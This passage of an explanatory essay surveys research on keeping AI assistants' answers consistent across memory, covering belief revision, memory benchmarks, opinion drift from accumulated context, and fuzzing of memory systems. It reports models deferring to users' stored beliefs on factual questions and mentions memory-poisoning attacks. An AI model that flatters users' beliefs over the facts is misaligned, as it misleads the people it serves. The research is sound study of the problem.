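- *Inclusion:* $K * \alpha \subseteq K + \alpha$. Revision adds nothing beyond the new sentence and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
- *Vacuity:* if $\neg\alpha \notin K$, then $K + \alpha \subseteq K * \alpha$. If the new sentence conflicts with nothing, revision removes nothing.
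- *Extensionality:* if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are logically equivalent, then $K * \alpha = K * \beta$. Two equivalent wordings of the new information have the same effect.

Inclusion and vacuity express the idea of *minimal change*. They fully determine the result when the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, but when it conflicts with them, there is a choice about which beliefs to give up. In an example from *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. If compatriots are people born in the same country, giving up any one of the three beliefs restores consistency.

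AGM handles such choices by listing the largest subsets of the old beliefs that are consistent with the new information and applying a preference among them. Here, each subset contains two of the three beliefs. A program could keep one pair or, more cautiously, only what several pairs have in common. Keeping only what all three share would leave none of the original beliefs. The preference usually ranks beliefs by how firmly the person or program holds them, but Almeida and Casals point out that the theory gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from.

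They also list a criticism that affects the jacket example. Once beliefs are in the set, AGM doesn't distinguish observed beliefs from inferred ones. The postulates therefore allow the washing advice to remain after the jacket is found to be cotton. Minimal change is even a reason to keep the advice, because it doesn't conflict with the label. Later versions of the theory use *belief bases*, which list only explicitly held beliefs, so a conclusion that was only derived can be removed along with its source.

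AGM also has trouble when the world changes. Suppose an assistant knows that exactly one of two jackets, the red or the blue, is in stock, and then learns that the red one is. The news doesn't conflict with the old belief, so under AGM's vacuity postulate the assistant keeps that belief and concludes that the blue jacket is out of stock. That is right if a colleague has just looked at the shelf, but wrong if a van has just delivered red jackets, since the blue one may have been there all along. Logicians often call the first kind of change *revision* and the second *update*, and the same sentence can require either one, depending on how the news came about.

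### When the newest input is the model's own answer

The success postulate gives every new input priority. This works for the care label, which is better evidence than the assistant's earlier answer, but not for a new answer that the model generated from the same weights and information as the last one.

Suppose a model answers a yes–no question correctly 60% of the time, and the system revises its record with each new answer. The record always matches the latest answer, so it is right 60% of the time however often people ask. If the system instead kept five independent answers and took the majority, it would be right about 68% of the time. Each independent answer is therefore useful evidence, but later answers deserve no more weight than earlier ones. Almeida and Casals note that in AGM new information loses its privileged status as soon as it enters the set. A record that worked this way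 would let each new answer replace the previous one, and would fail the order test.

Some logicians have dropped the assumption that new information is always accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes "non-prioritized" models, in which a program may reject some inputs. Eduardo Fermé's doctoral thesis presents an operation based on AGM revision that does not always accept new information.

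According to Almeida and Casals, such systems can accept an input, reject it or accept part of it, depending on how credible it is. An answer record could be updated in the same way, according to what supports each input. A policy document would overrule an earlier answer about the policy. A user's word would normally be enough to change their recorded address, but not the recorded capital of Morocco. A new answer from the model without new evidence would count as one more sample and would not overwrite earlier answers.

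Rejecting new answers by default would cause the opposite problem, because the system would keep its first answer even if it was a mistake. The system needs to compare the support for the two answers, regardless of which came first. If neither has better support, it can keep both and mark the question as open.

### Several conclusions with probabilities

Most agent memories store a single conclusion from each observation. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that this can make an error permanent. In their example, an agent calls an online service several times, gets no reply and records that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never learns that the problem was a temporary limit on requests.

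Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions and shows them all to the agent with their probabilities. When an observation supports a candidate with probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, as estimated by a language model. A candidate at 0.70 that receives support of 0.70 rises to 0.91, and a second observation of the same strength takes it to 0.97. The probabilities of rival candidates don't have to add up to 1. If an observation supports a rival, BeliefMem cuts the old candidate to 0.25, though it keeps the earlier value in a history.

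This cut restores much of the success postulate. New conclusions start with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, so one contrary observation can put a rival conclusion ahead of one that had reached 0.99 after many observations. The update rule also treats observations as independent. If a system applied it to its own repeated answers, an answer that started at 0.70 would reach the maximum of 0.99 after three repetitions at the same strength, even if the model had just copied its earlier answer each time.

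Liao and colleagues first tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, its average word overlap with the correct answers was 42.4%, compared with 35.2% for Mem0 when they ran it themselves and 41.0% in the figures Mem0's developers published. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks, and 59.9% when they built the memory from half as many demonstrations. The best competing method completed 54.0%, and the model without memory 22.4%.

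Most of BeliefMem's benefit seems to come from keeping alternative conclusions. Its success rate in ALFWorld fell from 59.9% to 28.7% when it kept only the most probable conclusion, but only to 51.8% when it kept all the candidates and hid their probabilities.

The researchers built the ALFWorld memory before the test began, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the system corrects errors during use. To test this, they took 102 entries with seriously wrong conclusions and gave the system ten more observations about each, drawn at random from helpful and misleading ones. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many entries as a memory that stored single conclusions.

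### Passing remarks and lasting changes

A new remark may also conflict with a stored fact without anything having really changed. A coffee drinker who orders tea one afternoon may still prefer coffee. PreCoMem, the system that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe, gives every belief about a user a weight between 0 and 1. It calculates a surprise score for each new message:

$$S = \rho\,\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{meaning}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{conflict}}\big].$$

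The two distances measure how far the message is in meaning from the retrieved beliefs and how strongly it contradicts them. The factor $\rho$ is close to 1 when retrieval clearly favours one stored belief, and close to 0 when it finds many that match about equally well. The score determines what happens next:

| Score | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Maintain | Raises the weights of beliefs that the message supports |
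| 0.2 to 0.6 | Profile | Stores a hypothesis with a weight of 0.50 to 0.70, which becomes a fact if later support raises it to 0.80 |
| Above 0.6 | Correct | Stores a new fact with a weight of 0.85 and lowers the weights of beliefs it contradicts |

The last operation changes a contradicted belief's weight from $w$ to $w e^{-S\zeta}$, where $\zeta$ is a model's estimate of the contradiction's severity. A weight of 0.90 falls to about 0.45 if $S$ is 0.7 and the contradiction is complete. The old belief then ranks below the new fact but stays in the store.

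The published formula sets a high threshold for a correction, since $\rho$ itself must exceed 0.6. If the system retrieves ten beliefs and nine score equally, the tenth needs about 80% of the total score for even a flat contradiction to trigger a correction.

PreCoMem's design separates passing remarks from lasting changes, but its "Correct" operation does not separate errors from changes, so the name is slightly misleading. One user might say "I was never a vegetarian" and another "I stopped being a vegetarian last month." In both cases, PreCoMem would lower the weight of the old belief and store a new fact. The difference matters if someone later asks what the user ate last year. A model could find the answer in the original messages, which PreCoMem also keeps, but the belief's weight does not show it.

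PreCoMem seems to do this fairly well. Zhong and colleagues built conversations of 350 messages in which a user's attitude gradually reverses. After the reversal, PreCoMem recovered to 84% accuracy, while three competing systems levelled off at 78% to 80% and Mem0 stayed at 54%. Without the Profile operation, PreCoMem reached only 72%. On LongMemEval-S, an independent set of 500 questions about long chat histories, it scored 89.4%, against 86.2% for the strongest rival. Its lead was somewhat larger on questions where a newer fact had replaced an older one.

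### Whether agents notice a stale memory

A *stale memory* is a stored item that was true when the system wrote it but no longer is. Users often don't say that a fact has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models and memory systems could infer such changes. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without referring to it, and placed both remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation.

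In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the change has to carry over from one fact to another. A user cycles to work every day, for example, and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked three questions about each scenario:

- *Direct:* does the user still cycle to work?
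- *False assumption:* since the user rides every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- *Ordinary request:* can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of correct replies. In each pair, the first number is for changes to the same fact and the second for changes that carry over.

| System | Direct | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
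| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

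Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. Newer models may do better, since the tested models date from early 2026 or before.

LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got more than half of those wrong. The problem began when it stored the new remark. It found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases, but judged that only 3.3% of the old memories it found needed an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the old one usually ranked first for direct questions.

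CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision when new information arrives. A model checks each old memory that the information might affect and decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. The answering model then uses only the memories that are still active. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving its results on the direct questions and the false assumptions. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

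Every scenario contains a memory that no longer holds, so the scores don't show how often a system would discard a memory that is still true. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats as invalid the belief that the user lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, and a careful assistant might ask.

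Deleting "cycles to work" when the user breaks a leg creates another problem, because the fact will probably be true again in a few months. An out-list would handle this well. The system could base the commute plan on the cycling habit unless the store contains "the user is injured", and cycling would return to the plan when that entry is removed.

### Stored reasons and the system's own judgments

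BeliefMem and PreCoMem both link each belief to the conversation it came from. A person can use the link to check the evidence, but it doesn't show whether one belief depends on another, and PreCoMem updates each belief independently. If either system stored the three answers about the jacket and the fabric was then corrected, it would have no record that the washing advice depended on the fabric. CUPMem does look for such effects, using a general scheme of which kinds of fact affect which others, together with a model's judgment, whereas Doyle's programs followed recorded justifications. CUPMem can therefore infer that moving house probably affects a commute, but it could miss a connection specific to one answer.

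Fortunate Recall, Mullick and Tüzün's system, labels each fact as active, superseded, expired or retracted. It stores when an event happened separately from when the system received the information. It replaces an old value with a new one only if both describe the same attribute of the same subject and the evidence is strong. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not.

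On a benchmark that Mullick and Tüzün wrote, Fortunate Recall answered 76.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for MemoryOS and 61% for Mem0. It also sorts facts into eleven categories that fade at different speeds, but removing the categories barely changed the share of correct answers, so the simpler labels and dates seem to account for its higher score. The categories did reduce the rate of made-up answers from 24.2% to 12.0%.

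All these systems mainly store facts about users or a task's surroundings. Many of their conclusions are a model's own inferences, such as a guess about a user's mood, but the user or the environment can supply better evidence on these matters. A rule that favours recent information does little harm there, because people usually know where they live and what they drink. The experiments did not test a record of the model's own verdicts, such as moral advice or refund decisions, where the newest entry may be only another sample from the model. Cochinescu's small system, described earlier, is closer to such a record, but it stores facts and does not record which answers depend on which.

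A record of refund decisions would need to store the policy clause and the facts that each decision relied on. If the shop later found that its assistant had misread a clause, it could reopen the decisions based on the misreading. If the shop had instead changed the clause, it could leave the old decisions alone and apply the new wording from the date of the change.

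## When memory itself makes answers inconsistent

Persistent memory can also create contradictions. Text that builds up in a context can change the opinions a model expresses. Notes about a user can alter answers to unrelated questions, and a mistake in memory can spread to later answers.

### What assistants remember about their users

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *PersistBench* how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep a user's preferences and facts about the user from one conversation to the next. System prompts that outsiders extracted suggest that the software usually puts the same list of notes into the context at the start of every conversation, without searching for the relevant ones. A note such as "The user is vegetarian" would then be in the context whether the user asks for a recipe or about income tax. ChatGPT can write a new note after any message, and Claude can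 write one at the end of a conversation.

Such a list describes the user and doesn't record the assistant's earlier answers. Pulipaka and colleagues mention no step that checks a new answer against old ones. If an assistant told someone last week that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh, it couldn't use notes about that person's diet and job to check this week's answer against last week's. Their sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the products may have changed since.

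### Opinions that drift as text accumulates

A model's opinions can change within a single context, much as earlier verdicts sway later ones. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again with the text of the task still in the context. They recorded which side the model took (such as supporting veganism) and, separately, which action it chose (such as booking a vegan restaurant) when a practical task implied a position.

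In the debate and persuasion tasks, a second model argued with the first for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that some models accept and others refuse. In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, such as *Mandate for Leadership 2025* or *Development as Freedom*. In the research task, it searched the web and took notes. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion.

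Each pair of percentages below gives the share of answers that changed, first for stated opinions and then for actions.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
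| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The debate figures are less alarming than they look, because a good argument is a proper reason to change one's mind and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which models from different companies often disagree. The reading results are more worrying, because the model's stated opinions moved towards the politics of whatever it had read even though nobody was trying to persuade it.

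Geng and colleagues then tested whether the model was responding to evidence in the text. For each survey question, they found the sentences closest to its topic and replaced them with a placeholder. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the complete conservative texts, and still changed 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. DeepSeek's shifts were much smaller and went up in some versions and down in others. If removing the passages about gun control doesn't weaken a shift on gun control, the shift probably comes from the general tone of the text. Such a shift would fail the working definition of principled consistency, under which only evidence should change an answer. The researchers caution that selecting sentences by similarity may have missed some relevant ones.

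Some answers would also have changed if the model had answered twice, and the main results don't subtract this variation. GPT-5's stated opinions changed only 1.7% of the time after web research, so chance can explain little of the 13.5% after reading. Chance could explain more of the change in its actions, which changed about 10% of the time after either task. The actions of Gemini and Grok also changed about as often after light research as after a long text, as one would expect if much of the change were ordinary variation.

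The study measured drift within one context, immediately after the task, and did not test how long the shifts last. A persistent memory could carry the same text into new conversations, and a user might then find that the assistant's view of a moral question had changed since last month.

### Notes that intrude on other questions

PersistBench tests the notes themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 invented notes about a user, followed by a question. The benchmark has three groups of cases:

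- *Leakage* (200 cases): some notes come from another part of the user's life and are irrelevant, but might still colour the reply.
- *Deference* (200 cases): the question calls for an objective answer, and the notes record what the user believes or identifies with. The researchers call this failure memory-induced sycophancy.
- *Useful memory* (100 cases): a good reply requires one or more of the notes.

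A second model graded the replies. For leakage and deference, the evaluated model answered each question three times and failed the case if any of the three replies was bad. These are the failure rates, in percent, for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Leakage | Deference | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
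| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

Ordinary users will see these failures much less often. A search program varied the notes and questions until they reliably caused the failure in three models, and the researchers then kept the cases that also worked on other models. Counting the worst of three replies raises the figures further. If each reply fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in three is

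$$1 - (1-p)^3,$$

which is 53% when $p$ is only 22%. A model with the median leakage rate therefore gave a bad reply somewhere between 22% and 53% of the time, depending on how the failures cluster.

The notes seem to cause the failures. When the researchers swapped the notes at random between cases, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former rate. Removing the notes also greatly reduced deference, though some remained. Leakage was most common from notes about a user's education and formative experiences into questions about health, where the failure rate was 61%.

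One remedy is to show the model only the relevant notes. Setting a similarity threshold of 60% cut average leakage from 50% to zero and deference from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a needed note rose from 20% to 97%, so the system had in effect stopped using its memory. Having a separate model choose the notes had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use a needed note rose from 19% to 27%, but deference hardly changed. This is probably because a user's belief about vaccines is on the same topic as a question about vaccines, so a relevance filter will let it through. The model has to treat the note as information about the user, not as evidence about vaccines.

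Instructions helped somewhat. An optimisation program wrote the best prompt using examples of failures. That prompt told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as fact, which gave a better balance than telling it to ignore notes by default.

### One user's answers and another's

Deference has an odd effect on consistency. Suppose a model without memory answers a disputed factual question with "yes" 70% of the time. Two separate conversations then give the same answer with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, whoever is asking. Now suppose that Anna's notes record that she believes the claim and Ben's record that he rejects it, and that the model says "yes" to Anna 90% of the time and to Ben 10% of the time. In general, if two conversations produce "yes" with probabilities $a$ and $b$, they agree with probability

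$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

| Pair of conversations | Chance of the same answer, no memory (%) | Chance of the same answer, with notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Anna | 58 | 82 |
| Ben and Ben | 58 | 82 |
| Anna and Ben | 58 | 18 |

Memory has made the assistant's answers to each person more consistent, but the two people's answers now differ more from each other. Anna will find the assistant more dependable than before, and so will a developer who tests repeat consistency from a single account, because the same notes are in the context every time. The contradiction appears only when somebody compares two accounts, but the answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on whose account it is.

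The probabilities are invented, and PersistBench didn't put the same question to users with opposite beliefs. But a model that defers to each user's beliefs will give inconsistent answers whenever users disagree. A record shared by all users would avoid this, but it would expose everyone to the same mistakes and might reveal users' private details to each other.

Some differences between the answers users receive are legitimate. A note in memory that a user takes warfarin should change the model's advice about ibuprofen, but a note about what the user believes about ibuprofen should not.

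### Changing the memory and keeping the question

*Fuzzing* tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to memory systems with a program called U-Fuzz. Other researchers have shown that attackers can corrupt an agent's memory to steer its later behaviour, but U-Fuzz looks for failures that occur when every stored entry is legitimate.

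The program starts from a copy of a memory built up over a long conversation, along with a question about it. It then changes either the question or the memory, but never both at once. Three of the tests change the memory:

| Test | Example of a change | Fixed question | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | The user now plays tennis every other Sunday, not every Sunday | How often does the user play? | The new entry is missing from the search results, or the old one ranks above it |
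| Deletion | The system deletes the fact that Caroline researched adoption agencies | What did Caroline research? | The system still retrieves or uses the deleted fact |
| Unrelated change | The system stores something new about Caroline's adoption process | Which instruments does Melanie play? | The answer changes, or the entries that support it do |

The unrelated-change test is a direct version of the irrelevance test. Before sending the agent the question, the program checks the system's logs or stored entries to confirm that each change took effect. It doesn't ask the agent whether it has forgotten something, because the answer would depend on the behaviour being tested.

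Meng and colleagues tested four memory systems on two sets of long conversations. The next table gives the number of different failures U-Fuzz found, averaged over three runs.

| Conversations and changes | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, memory changes only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| LoCoMo, memory and question changes | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, memory changes only | 28.7 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 26.0 |
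| LongMemEval-S, memory and question changes | 40.3 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 42.7 |

Each LoCoMo search ran 8,000 tests and each LongMemEval-S search ran 4,000. Dividing failures by tests doesn't give a failure rate, because the program counts each distinct failure once and steers towards behaviour it hasn't seen before. The paper doesn't break the totals down by kind of test. Leaving out any one kind lowered the total on LoCoMo, so each seems to find failures the others miss. The update and deletion tests mattered more for Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of linked items, than for Mem0. The unrelated-change tests mattered less than the update and deletion tests.

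Many of the failures may never reach a user. The update test fails a system whenever the old tennis schedule ranks above the new one, but a model that reads both might still answer correctly. In a further experiment, U-Fuzz had access only to the final replies, which GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from Mem0's or Graphiti's results. It still found failures, so some do reach the user, although a few of those could be due to sampling.

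STALE, described earlier, tested whether systems notice that a fact has changed when nobody tells them. The update test is easier because the new information is explicit, and the deletion test is easier still. A system that fails either test may still base its next answer on information the user has corrected or told it to forget, even though the user has good reason to think the problem is fixed.

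### Mistakes that spread from one answer to the next

Some memory entries are wrong from the start. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that checks a memory system after each operation instead of checking only its final answers. The tested systems introduced errors while extracting and updating memories, and these errors accumulated and reached the answers.

In one example, an assistant misremembers a user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user thanks it and mentions "my friends Linda and Joseph", but the memory system stores Mark. A later conversation can then retrieve the assistant's mistake as if it were a fact the user had supplied.

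Agents that learn from experience store whole tasks, including what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves similar past tasks and puts them in the context as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this *experience-following*. This helps when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may make it worse. The system then stores the new result as another bad example.

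A small calculation shows what this can do. Let $r$ be the agent's error rate when it works alone, $f$ the share of tasks on which it follows a stored example, and $e$ the share of stored examples that are wrong. Its overall error rate is then

$$f e + (1 - f)\, r.$$

Suppose $r$ is 40% and $f$ is one half. With a store of correct examples, the agent makes errors on 20% of its tasks. If it adds every result to the store, a fifth of the first new entries are wrong. This raises $e$, which makes errors more common in the next entries. Both rates climb towards 40%, and the benefit of the memory disappears. If errors also grow as the agent copies them, it could end up making more errors than it would with no memory.

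Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding to an agent's memory, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networks of connected devices. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| What the agent adds to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
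|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, though the difference was trivial for network attacks. Under the strictest policy, the driving agent kept improving as its store grew. That policy needs an answer key, which agents in real use don't have, so the third row is the realistic one. Having a model approve the results nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but the driving agent performed worse than when nothing was added.

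These agents solved tasks with known answers, and the study measured accuracy rather than consistency. But an answer record works the same way. If it stores every answer, experience-following makes the system more consistent over time, whether or not the answers are good.

### A mistake that survives rewriting

Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, using the old summary, their last action and what they now observe. Each rewrite can correct a mistake or copy it. Choi and colleagues use the term *self-consistency bias* for when a false claim persists from one version of the summary to the next.

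They traced this in one run of a small Llama model acting in a text-based simulation. The agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed it in a bathroom and described the pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims, but the rewritten summary corrected only the room. The false claim about the pot survived several more rewrites, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and dropped out of the summary without being corrected. Meanwhile, the summary had become wrong about the room again.

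Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. It does show that contrary evidence in the context, even evidence as plain as an empty pot, isn't always enough.

They also tried four additional training objectives for agents of this kind. The most successful, which trained the model to predict a measure of progress on the task, raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. Nobody checked whether false claims became less persistent, and a higher score wouldn't show that they had. Even if errors did disappear sooner, the memory wouldn't necessarily be better, because a model that dropped most of its summary at each step would quickly lose its errors along with facts it needed.

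### Screening entries before they enter the store

If errors are hard to remove, a system could try to keep them out. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a check at the moment of writing. Before the system stores a statement $m$ that it has drawn from a source text $c$, it asks a model $K$ times how strongly the text supports the statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. It stores the statement only if the average score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

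$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(m, c) \ \ge\ \tau.$$

Zhang and Li recommend $K = 5$ and $\tau = 0.7$. To test the check, they took true statements from conversations and changed one detail in each. "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago", for instance, became "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago". They then offered the system equal numbers of true and false statements, so that half the entries would be false without screening. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B as the checker:

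| Material | False entries among those stored (%) | True statements accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | 1.2 | 100 |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 34.1 | 58 |
| Conversations based on personal profiles (MSC) | 36.7 | 93 |

The check was almost perfect on the invented texts, which were short and unambiguous, but much less accurate on real conversations. The percentages imply that it let in 15 of the 50 false statements from LoCoMo and 22 of the 41 from MSC, although the researchers had already put the true versions in memory for comparison. It also rejected 21 of the 50 true statements from LoCoMo. Other models did better, and Gemma 31B and Llama 3.3 70B lowered the share of false entries from LoCoMo to about 19%, but they still rejected at least 32% of the true statements. The check requires explicit support, while people often mention facts in passing or spread them over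 several messages.

An overly strict check on what gets stored can also make answers inconsistent. If the system rejects a true fact, the model won't have it in the next conversation and may guess.

### Errors that a model makes every time

Querying the checker repeatedly hardly helped. For Qwen on the invented texts, with a more lenient threshold than the recommended one, going from one query to ten raised the share of true entries in the store from 93.1% to 94.4%. This is likely because the checker mostly made the same mistake each time.

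This limit applies to screening by self-agreement in general, because it removes mistakes the model makes only some of the time and leaves those it makes every time. Suppose a system stores an answer only if the model gives it $K$ times in a row. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability $p$ at each attempt, the system stores it with probability $p^K$. For $K = 5$ and $p = 0.6$ that is about 8%, so the rule catches most errors of this sort. If $p = 1$, the system always stores the wrong answer, and these mistakes will look the most trustworthy afterwards.

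Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer general-knowledge and science questions 16 times each, once with greedy decoding and 15 times with some randomness. They counted a *self-consistent error* when all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Across open models from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors where the answers varied, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, at least among these models from 2024.

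They then tested ways of detecting the errors. One method samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Each method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models and both sets of questions, the sampling method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on wavering errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate self-consistent errors as less suspicious than correct answers, which sometimes varied a little. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true did somewhat better on these errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75.

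ConsistencyGate is less exposed to this problem than a plain vote because it compares each statement with a source text. If the text says Alice graduated in 2012 and the system is about to store 2015, the checker can detect the mismatch. Zhang and Li acknowledge that when the text doesn't settle the matter, the checker may still approve a plausible false claim every time. They recommend the check for entries drawn from documents and software tool output.

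In an answer record, though, the source text is the model's own answer. If an assistant wrongly says that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh, and the system is about to store that claim, the conversation fully supports the entry. This kind of check can establish that the record matches what the assistant said, but the system needs information from outside the conversation to determine whether the answer was true.

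A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small detector on the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, then added another trained on the activity of a second model reading the same answer. On a different set of questions from the one used in training, scores for self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. When the second model was large, most of the performance came from its activity. In one comparison, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87, and adding the original model's activity raised this to 0.88. A company could therefore use the method even if it can't see inside the model whose answers it stores, but it would need examples of right and wrong answers to train the detector, and misconceptions that both models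 share would still get into the store.
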